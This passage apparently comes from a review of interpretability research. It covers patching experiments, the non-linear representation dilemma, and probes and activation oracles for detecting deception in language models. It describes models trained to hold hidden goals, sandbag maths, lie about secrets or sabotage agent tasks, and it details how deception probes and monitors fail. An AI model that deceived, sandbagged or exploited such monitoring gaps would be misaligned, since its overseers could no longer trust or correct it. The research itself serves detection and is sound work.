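| N / B^D, and the same rounded down | D digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The steps appear in a sensible order, with B^D first and the answer last. A baseline linear regression on the three raw input numbers does far worse than the probes.

Darade and Thorat report that training closed 98 percent of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect 1 for B^D at layer 0, and 89 percent for the answer at layer 9. For the quotient, N / B^D, it closed no more than about 33 percent at the D position in any layer. The quotient's trained R² of 0.96 at layer 2 therefore implies an untrained R² of roughly 0.94 or more, which the linear regression on raw numbers did not reveal. The D position comes after N and B in the prompt, so even random attention can bring information about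 both of them there.

To find out what the rest of the network uses from the D position, they first stopped the two output positions, where the network predicts the answer's two decimal digits, from attending to it. Blocking this attention in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 still left accuracy at 91 percent. Blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35 percent. The output positions can therefore get most of what they need from D very early, before the point where probes read the quotient best. But probes could already read the quotient well in early layers, so the timing doesn't show what information the output positions receive.

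Patching does. Attention moves information through two vectors that it computes at each position: a key, which affects how much attention the position receives, and a value, which is the content it passes on. Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from the D position with those from a donor run. They did this at every layer and left everything else as it was, including the residual stream at the D position. Each source prompt had three donors, each differing from it in one number and having a different correct answer:

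| Donor differs in | Source's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

For example, a source with N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1 has the answer 15, and a donor with N = 100 and the same B and D has a quotient of 6.25 and the answer 6. If the output positions read the quotient from the D position, patching that position from this donor should change the answer from 15 to 6, but donors of this type never changed an answer in the experiment. Donors with a different base also had no effect, even though their B^D differs whenever D is above 0, so the output positions do not read B^D from the D position either.

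The route seems to carry only D itself, and it does so across several layers. With only layer 1 patched, 68 percent of answers followed the donor, ranging from 43 to 81 percent across the three networks.

N and B might still combine elsewhere before they reach the output. Darade and Thorat therefore searched for a small set of attention routes sufficient for the task. The sets they found used about a fifth of the candidate connections and gave correct answers 93.4 percent of the time. In these sets, N, B and D travelled to the output positions mostly along separate routes, and 17 of the 18 routes found were the same in all three networks. These routes are nearly sufficient, but other sets might suffice too.

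The conclusion is only that the network represents the quotient at the D position and that the route from there to the output does not transmit it. Darade and Thorat do not claim that the network never computes the quotient on the way to its answer. They did not trace how the output positions combine N, B and D, and the network may well compute B^D and the quotient there. They suggest that this could explain the probe results. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at the output positions may also run at the D position, where the network does not use the result.

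### A readable belief that patches do not move

Similar tests on pretrained language models have produced mixed results. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, the study of hidden Markov processes from July 2026, patched the ideal belief about the hidden state in three ways. One patch replaced the whole residual-stream vector. Another replaced only the part along the eight directions in which the activations varied most. The most specific patch made the smallest change that would move the probe's reading to the donor's belief. For a probe with a single weight vector w, that change is

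Δh = (donor's value − current reading) · w / (w·w)

The study scored a patch by how often the model's most likely next token became the one that the donor's belief implies. It used only pairs of sequences whose most likely hidden states differed, which largely prevents an ineffective patch from scoring well.

In Qwen-3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers, all three patches generally steered the predictions. The one exception was at layers 0 to 2 when the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy. A probe could read the belief from those layers, but no patch there steered the predictions. A likely reason is that later layers recompute the belief from earlier tokens, which the patch had not altered.

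Every patch failed in OLMo-2-1B despite high probe scores, but this result differs slightly from the one in the base-digit networks. Replacing the whole vector after the last layer must produce the model's ordinary prediction for the donor sequence. If that still counts as a failure, the model's ordinary predictions must differ from those the ideal belief implies. The study describes OLMo as performing below the optimum on this task. OLMo may therefore contain enough information to work out the belief but be unable to use it to make good predictions.

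The study also tested an alternative feature, the prediction based on the last token alone. Probes could read it from Qwen's activations for both processes. Patching it had essentially no effect when the hidden state changed slowly, but worked nearly as well as patching the ideal belief when the last token was nearly enough to identify the state. In the second case, the two features are so similar that a successful patch is little evidence of which one the model uses.

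### When any algorithm fits any network

In the base-digit experiment, the researchers chose what to swap by hand. Distributed alignment search trains a map to make the swaps succeed, so a flexible enough map might produce the success by itself. That is the point of the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which allows any invertible function in place of the rotation R. It rests on five assumptions:

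- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, which the injectivity theorem makes plausible for transformers.
- At every layer, some activations exist that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The construction works like a lookup table. Since no two inputs share the same activations, the map can identify the input, run the algorithm on it, and write the variable's value into one coordinate and the input's identity into the others. After a swap, the inverse map receives the source's identity and the donor's value, looks up the algorithm's answer for that combination, and returns activations that make the later layers produce that answer. The map therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only has to be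 able to produce every output.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, because the theorem shows only that they exist, not that gradient descent can find them. In one task, the model chooses between two names to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent even on models with random weights, which the theorem does not cover because they cannot do the task.

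On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

The choice of map also affects which layers seem to represent a variable. In a second task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the IIA for the two equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer kept them in a usable form. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. However, the most complex map also reached an IIA of more than 80 percent for a random network on the same task.

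Sutter and colleagues call the result the non-linear representation dilemma. Some networks store information nonlinearly, so a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables. Allowing any map makes success meaningless. Researchers have no accepted principle for choosing a point between these extremes. This is the old dispute about how powerful a probe should be, which many researchers had hoped interventions would settle.

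### Ways out of the dilemma

One reply is to limit the map. In the Pythia experiments, the linear maps' scores followed the model's ability much more closely than the nonlinear maps' scores did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formalize the intuition. Even linear maps sometimes achieved an IIA above the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Harding proposes allowing only decoders that the network's later layers could plausibly implement. If the next step is a weighted sum, for example, the decoder should be linear. This restriction rules out much less when the decoder stands in for twenty further layers.

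Testing the map on new inputs is another safeguard, but only if they differ from the training inputs in whatever respect the map could have memorised. In most of the experiments, the maps for random networks did well on test examples that were absent from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map failed, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule. Running the same search on an untrained network, as one would for a probe, directly measures how well the map can do without anything the network has learned.

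A researcher can also require the account to predict results it was not fitted to. The patches in the base-digit experiment met this requirement because they used no trained map and the rival accounts predicted different results in advance for changing only N or B. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that result.

In *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, Zhang and Ma (2026) asked whether a transformer internally tracks which kind of statistical method to use. They trained transformers on small prediction problems that suit different methods. Some had outliers, some depended on only a few input variables, and some were best solved by looking at nearby examples. Before testing, they set three requirements for a feature that tracks the method. It had to change when the type of data changed but the format did not, and stay the same when only the wording or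 layout changed. Editing it also had to change the apparent method more than it harmed the answer.

The last requirement helps distinguish a meaningful effect from general damage to the network. Zhang and Ma record how often an edit switches the network to the intended method, how often it switches it to a different one, and how much of the answer's quality remains. An edit that merely broke the network would do poorly on the first and third measures. Zhang and Ma report that their patching controls support the existence of such a feature in the larger models, but they describe the tests as converging evidence, not direct proof of an internal algorithm.

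### Harding's three criteria

Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to say when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about it, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding turns each criterion into a test:

- **Information:** a probe predicts the property well on new inputs.
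- **Use:** making the property less readable, while leaving other properties alone, makes the output worse.
- **Misrepresentation:** on an input that the network gets wrong, moving the property to its true value makes the output better.

Harding illustrates the last test with a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

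Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and accepts that a network can meet them to different degrees. The experiments differ mainly on the second one:

| Feature | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient at the D position | Yes, but nearly as much before training | Not by the route to the output |
| Ideal belief in Qwen | Yes | Yes, except in the first layers for one process |
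| Ideal belief in OLMo | Yes | No patch worked |
| Order of names in untrained Pythia models | Yes, for a nonlinear decoder | Swaps succeed, but the map can account for this |

Edits to the board in Othello and to the plan in Sokoban also provide good evidence of use.

None of the experiments in the table tested misrepresentation in Harding's sense. They put a different value into an ordinary run, which can show that the network acts on a false value, but not that false values cause the network's own mistakes. Arithmetic would be a convenient place to test this. For example, a model might answer 75 to 47 + 38 while a probe finds no carry. If switching the carry on changes the answer to 85, a misrepresented carry is a good explanation of the error. If the answer stays at 75, the mistake probably arose somewhere else, or the probe's direction is not the one the network uses.

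## Probing language models for truth and deception

No program can determine whether a language model is lying, whereas a short program can compute a carry or an Othello board. Most of this research defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, so the label depends on the model's beliefs as well as the facts. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider a model that has learned in training to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Deception is broader than lying, since an omission or a true statement can also mislead.

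Probing studies therefore rely on labels that stand in for truth or deception. Each labeling method also introduces some other difference between the labeled groups, which a probe could learn instead of truth or deception.

### How researchers make the labels

| Method | Typical pair of examples | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | A city placed in the right or the wrong country | Wording, and how probable the model finds the statement |
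| Instructed honesty | The same sentence after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | The instruction itself |
| Role play | Characters with a reason to tell the truth or to deceive | The story, and what the character believes |
| Answers in one context | An answer that repeats or contradicts a fact in the prompt | Agreement with the prompt |
| Spontaneous answers | Uninstructed answers that a judge sorts into honest and deceptive | The topic, and the judge's errors |

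Instruction pairs label deception only indirectly. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) give a model statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after a prompt to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive. They drop the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot use whether the statement is true, and the label records only which instruction the model received.

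Labelling a statement as a real lie requires evidence that the model believes it is false. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), whose probe designs are described earlier, Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: the conversation contains clear evidence of the fact, the model states the fact when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or its training required it to learn the fact.

### From truth probes to lie detectors

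In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small networks on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and Marks and Tegmark reported that linear probes could do the same. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Garg also showed, using baselines, that wording alone can predict whether a statement is true in some of the early datasets.

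Most later studies report the AUROC, or AUC for short, which for a lie detector is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four lie-honest pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. A probe with an AUC near 0 has therefore found something closely related to the label, but it gives honest answers the higher scores.

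Negation can make a truth probe rank false statements above true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without "not". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements but had an AUC of about 0 on negated ones. In middle layers, they worked on both. One simple explanation is that the truth of a statement like "Paris is not in France" is the XOR of whether Paris and France belong together and whether the sentence contains "not". A linear probe cannot compute the XOR if the layer represents the two only separately, so a probe trained without negations may learn only whether the places belong together.

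In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied probes trained on instruction pairs to more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading, and reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. They also reported that the probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the share caught fell to 73.2 percent after they corrected it. The AUC cannot be used to detect such errors because it does not depend on a threshold.

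### One general probe or several specific ones

Natarajan and colleagues studied what makes a deception probe succeed. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUC, while each of the other factors explained less than 3 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 percent. These shares depend partly on how widely each factor varied. On Gemma, they tried only three layers, which limited how much of the variance the layer could explain.

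They then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers:

| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

One well-chosen probe gained 0.032, and matching the probe to the type of deception gained up to 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper limit, because a probe picked as the best of many on the test data may have scored highest partly by chance. Chance doesn't explain the whole gain. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent by chance. On artificial datasets, each built around one type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only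 eight.

They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. A probe that detects whether an answer fits the model's instructions would match the labels equally well. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the standard probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive. On the lowest-scoring dataset, in which models are pressured to lie about facts they have learned, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374 and the best specialised probe's was 0.697.

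### Instructed and spontaneous lies

People who monitor a model mostly want to catch lies that nobody asked for, but such lies are rare, so researchers usually train probes on lies the model was told to tell. In July 2026, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues published a direct comparison in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They applied a linear probe to the middle layer at the end of an answer. Each prompt contained sensitive facts, which the model could disclose or hide when a user asked. Over all deceptive answers, the AUC was 0.94 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion.

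Almost all of these answers came from models with instructions to deceive. Spontaneous deception made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive answers from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one. To compare the two kinds fairly, the July study calculated a paired AUC, the probability that a deceptive answer scores higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt:

| Deception | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
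|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Spontaneous, probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Spontaneous, probe trained on prewritten answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |

At the threshold in use, the probe flagged 9 percent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of the larger model's.

The spontaneous lies were also much subtler, and the pairing does not correct for this difference. In one case, a program that had delivered only 60 percent of the food it promised to a refugee shelter asks its AI for an update. The "deceptive" answer claims that the program meets 82 percent of its commitments, then admits that the last shipment was 40 percent short. The probe scored this answer 0.16, close to the 0.20 it gave the truthful one. The study does not present the low scores as strong evidence that the detector is broken.

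Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't instruct it to. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous examples may leave fainter traces, or have noisier labels, so that probes trained on them rely less on features specific to one setting.

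Detecting deception transferred better from instructed to spontaneous examples than identifying its type did. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93 percent for a probe trained on spontaneous examples.

Cooney and colleagues studied lies that come from training instead of a prompt. They trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs or behaviours. One type of model assumes that the user is a woman, translates the user's sentences into French with feminine endings, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers looked for evidence of each belief in the model's written reasoning, and tested some of the models on new tasks that rely on the belief indirectly.

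Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. For a probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models. For a second probe, which reads the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75, so part of the loss came from thresholds that no longer suited the trained models.

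The two probes failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the first probe stayed near chance, so it could not detect this style of lie. The second reached 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its drop.

### Personas that state falsehoods

A flat-earther who says that the Earth is flat is wrong but not lying. When a language model plays a flat-earther, it is unclear whose beliefs should determine whether it is lying. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) treats this as the difference between playing a role and adopting its beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the beliefs of the model's default assistant as the standard. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

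One study collected 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and from the same models answering as ordinary assistants. It tested whether eight published probes, and one version adapted to chat, could separate the factual answers from the false ones. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the persona's prompt. In the second, the persona's and the assistant's answers both followed the persona's prompt.

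A third test set truth against obedience. The model has to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones included:

| Training labels of the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
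| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers in one context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column suggests that these probes relied heavily on whether an answer follows instructions. Only one published probe scored above chance in that column, and it had ranked most of the persona answers the wrong way round.

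von Klinski and colleagues built their own probe to avoid this cue. Besides true and false statements, its training data contain yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Both answers appear in the data, labelled by whether they are correct, so in these examples obedience always goes with falsehood. The perfect score in the last column is no surprise, since the training data target that very cue. The result on personas is better evidence because no personas appeared in training, and across all three models the probe's AUC there never fell below 0.900.

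Some failures remain unexplained. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The probe may depend on an unidentified cue, or it may track the active persona's beliefs. In the second case, its ranking would be wrong only by the standard that von Klinski and colleagues chose.

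### Sabotage and unspoken deception

The best results so far come from combining more varied training data with probes that read more of the network. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. In most of them, the model answers a question and a user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and all four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed by reading the first answer alone or by learning that "yes" is honest. A check using an AI judge estimated that 0.74 percent of the labels were wrong.

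In the tests on AI agents, some runs included secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. The probes had to distinguish the steps after that task began from earlier steps in the same runs and from all steps in honest runs. A probe that only detected the secret instructions would have flagged the earlier steps too.

In two sets of such tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best text monitors, language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was larger under a strict limit on false alarms. When 1 percent of innocent steps were flagged on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the test data, and they expect false alarms to be a problem in real use. The agents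 were also instructed to commit sabotage, so these tests do not show how well the probes detect sabotage that an agent chooses on its own.

Other tests covered lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. Chinese models often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects without being told to lie. On all but the smallest model, all four probe designs separated these false statements from truthful answers with an AUC of at least 0.98. This is far better than the July result for spontaneous deception. However, this test used only answers that a judge considered clearly false or fully truthful, while many of the July lies were half-disclosures.

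Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' model types and one of their own. They asked each model about a hidden goal it had and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial could be a lie or the truth. For five of the eight models, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. For the two with gender secrets it was 0.81 and 0.83, and for one that deliberately does badly at maths it was 0.63. That last model may not have believed it had the goal when asked. Once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.93.

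The eighth model promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaves normally with free users. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94 percent of the model's denials to business customers and 2 percent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's persona for free users does not hold the belief. If so, a probe can miss a dangerous goal when the relevant persona is inactive.

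A simpler method did just as well on the hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying a lie. The median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe. Asking the follow-up question may therefore account for much of the detection performance in this test. In the sabotage tests, however, the best probe caught more cases than this method did at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

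### Why probes fail in new settings

A probe that fails in a new setting usually works after retraining there. Natarajan and colleagues' probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets when trained and tested on the same dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions scored 0.18 to 0.47 on another, while probes retrained on the new set scored 0.99. The new activations therefore contained enough information to predict the labels. There are three main explanations for why the original probes failed.

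A network may have several features for what people call truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe in Llama 3.3 70B on each of five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four types but barely beat chance (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user. After they removed the directions that worked for every type, the remaining directions for each type still predicted truth within that type but were close to useless for the others.

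A single probe trained on all the data also did well, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of general truth directions alongside the specific ones. But if one type of truth lies along w₁ and another along a perpendicular direction w₂, a probe along w₁ + w₂ can detect both even if they share no feature. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain the result of an intervention on a smaller Llama model. Most of the specific directions, when added, slightly favoured correct answers to factual questions, while the general one slightly favoured wrong answers.

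They also predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes' weight vectors:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so this measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on that dataset and nearly reproduces its labels. The other will also do well there if its scores correlate with the first probe's, so the measure describes good transfer but doesn't explain it.

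A second explanation is that the probe learned a cue that accompanied the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tests this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same with allies and opposite with rivals, so a probe trained only on allies could have learned either one. In a Gemma model that always deceived rivals, a truth probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 with rivals, while one trained on both groups had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

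The second score rules out the possibility that the model had stopped representing the truth, which the first score might have suggested. The second probe also had more training examples, and because the bit appears in the prompt, the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides related evidence from more natural data. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. They split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They used labels from the test setting to search for the components that helped most, but fitted the probe's weights only on role play. With 8 to 15 components, the probe performed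 nearly as well as one trained on the test setting.

| Components the probe could use | AUC, insider trading report | AUC, underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Role play therefore contained a usable signal, but the ordinary probe relied on other components. A language model that read descriptions of the components, without seeing the new setting, closed 78 percent of the gap in one case and 25 percent in the other. A small subspace may not always be enough. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that probes transferred to questions about obscure facts when they used the 256 leading directions, but not when they used 16 or fewer. However, those directions were not chosen for their usefulness in the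 new setting.

The remaining explanation is that the network keeps the same feature but encodes it differently in the new setting. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the original and retrained directions were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.08). This fits a change of encoding, but separate features or different cues would also produce it. Even two accurate probes for the same feature can point in very different directions, as the belief probes for Mess3 did.

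Retraining a probe can also create an apparent difference that is not in the network. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 variants of a prompt and trained a new probe on allies for each. On rivals, these probes' AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A fixed probe, trained on another prompt, scored at least 0.875 on every variant. The low scores therefore came from the new probes, not from a change in how the model encoded the bit.

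Better experiments could separate the three explanations. To test whether a probe relies on a cue, a researcher can vary truth, instructions and expected answers independently in the training data, then test the probe on a setting absent from that data. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues passed a test of this kind. Removing only the independent variation, while keeping the number of examples the same, would show how much of the gain comes from that variation.

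A researcher can test for a shared feature by training a probe on many types of deception and leaving one out. If the probe works on the omitted type, it has detected something the types share. If it fails but a probe retrained on that type succeeds, the model may represent that type with a separate feature or encode the same feature differently.

To test whether a model encodes the same feature differently in two settings or uses separate features, researchers can run the same neutral texts in both settings and learn a map from one set of activations to the other, without using truth labels. If the original probe works after this mapping, the encoding has changed. If it still fails, separate features become more likely, and interventions can test for them. For example, changing a feature specific to sycophancy should alter how often the model gives in to users but not how it answers factual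 questions when nobody has stated an opinion.

In Luikham's interventions, however, subtracting a direction learned from instructed fabrication turned 97 percent of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35 percent for random directions. The number of fabrications was small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the two kinds of lie share some of their mechanism, at least in that model.

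## Why some rules and concepts cannot be elicited

Retraining a deception probe for a new setting requires activations that still distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, and labels for both. For many rules and concepts, one or both of these are missing. A rule may be the same on every input, so there are no contrasting examples, or it may shape the network's behaviour without any activation representing it. People may be able to label a concept only on inputs where another concept would give the same labels. The network may also use different categories from the ones people use.

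### A rule that never changes

Suppose a network takes a whole number and outputs its remainder after division by 7. The remainder varies with the input (it is 3 for 10 and 4 for 11), so a researcher can label inputs with their remainders and train a probe to predict them. The modulus, 7, is also part of the procedure, but it is the same for every input. A probe that ignores the activations and always outputs "7" makes no errors, so a perfect score is not evidence that the network represents the modulus. More inputs would not help, because the network divides all of them by 7.

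The rule leaves a pattern across inputs. The inputs 3, 10 and 17 all produce the output 3, and some activations might follow cos(2πn/7), which also repeats every seven numbers. A researcher can find this period by comparing many runs, even if no activation in any single run represents the number 7. The researcher can also examine the weights.

To train a probe for the modulus, a researcher needs activations from networks that use different moduli. The researcher could train three networks to do arithmetic modulo 5, 7 and 11, then train a probe on activations from all three to predict the modulus. But the networks also differ in their random initial weights, so the probe could score perfectly by using differences unrelated to the modulus. To prevent this, the researcher needs several networks for each modulus and has to test the probe on networks not used to train it. Even then, the probe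 could fail on a new network that does represent the modulus, because networks trained from different starting weights may represent it along different directions. Fine-tuned copies of a single model are easier to compare because they start from the same weights.

### Twenty models with secret words

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, made such a comparison with 20 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They based the task on Taboo, a game in which players give clues to a word without saying it. Each model had one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Of the four models for each word, two learned to give clues and two learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. In each pair, one model trained only on Taboo conversations and the other on an equal mixture of Taboo and ordinary conversations. A model's secret word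 never changes, so different secret words can be contrasted only by comparing models.

Bersia and Gaintseva averaged the activations over each model's answer and trained linear probes to identify the word, with the original model as a sixth category. Guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. The probes were right more than 98 percent of the time at all three layers tested, even when the prompt was an unrelated question such as "What is 15 times 27?"

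These scores do not show that the probes detect the word, because the tests did not hold out whole models. Each model supplied about 100 examples of each type of prompt, and five-fold cross-validation split them at random, so a probe tested on 20 examples from a model had already trained on about 80 others from that model. It could have learned to recognise the 20 models and memorised a word for each. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this and conclude only that each model's activations carry a reliable signature that goes with its word.

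In another test, Bersia and Gaintseva trained a probe on five models, one per word, that shared the same type of fine-tuning, then tested it on unseen models with a different type. They report strong transfer, which makes it more likely that the probes detect something connected with the word. However, this test left out the unrelated questions, where the most obvious explanation for a probe's success is that it recognises the model. Models with the same word were also trained on overlapping conversations, so a probe might detect a trace of those texts. Writing separate conversations for each model would make this less likely.

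### Oracles with blind spots

A probe trained to detect five words can only choose among those five. An activation oracle can give other answers because it is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to Anthropic, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and researchers add the activations to its residual stream at those positions. The oracle learns to answer questions about the text that produced the activations and to predict the words that came before or after. Anthropic trained its oracles only on activations from the original models, but they could also find secrets in fine-tuned versions. They matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks.

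An oracle is a very powerful decoder, so it may compute an answer that the model under study never computed. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several facts about a user but has not combined them to infer that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict users' backgrounds might make that inference itself.

Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite error. They trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the fine-tuned models. An oracle trained on a "leaf" model might be expected to become a specialist at finding "leaf". Instead, it became worse at it. For the models that learned to give clues and trained only on Taboo conversations, the success rates were:

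| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The models that refused to give clues were harder for every oracle, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

The blind spot is in the oracle, not in the model it examines. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", and asked it for clues. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.011 and "moon" 0.239, while the "moon" oracle gave them 0.069 and 0.143. The oracle trained on the original model gave them 0.060 and 0.320. Each word therefore got its lowest probability from the oracle named after it.

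The oracles that failed to report the word still contained information about it. When they were given activations from prompts that asked for clues, linear probes on a late layer of these oracles identified the word about 93 percent of the time, nearly as often as in the oracle trained on the original model. These probes, too, were tested on familiar models. Bersia and Gaintseva found stronger evidence by removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, which raised the probability of the correct word to between 1.5 and 3 times its previous level.

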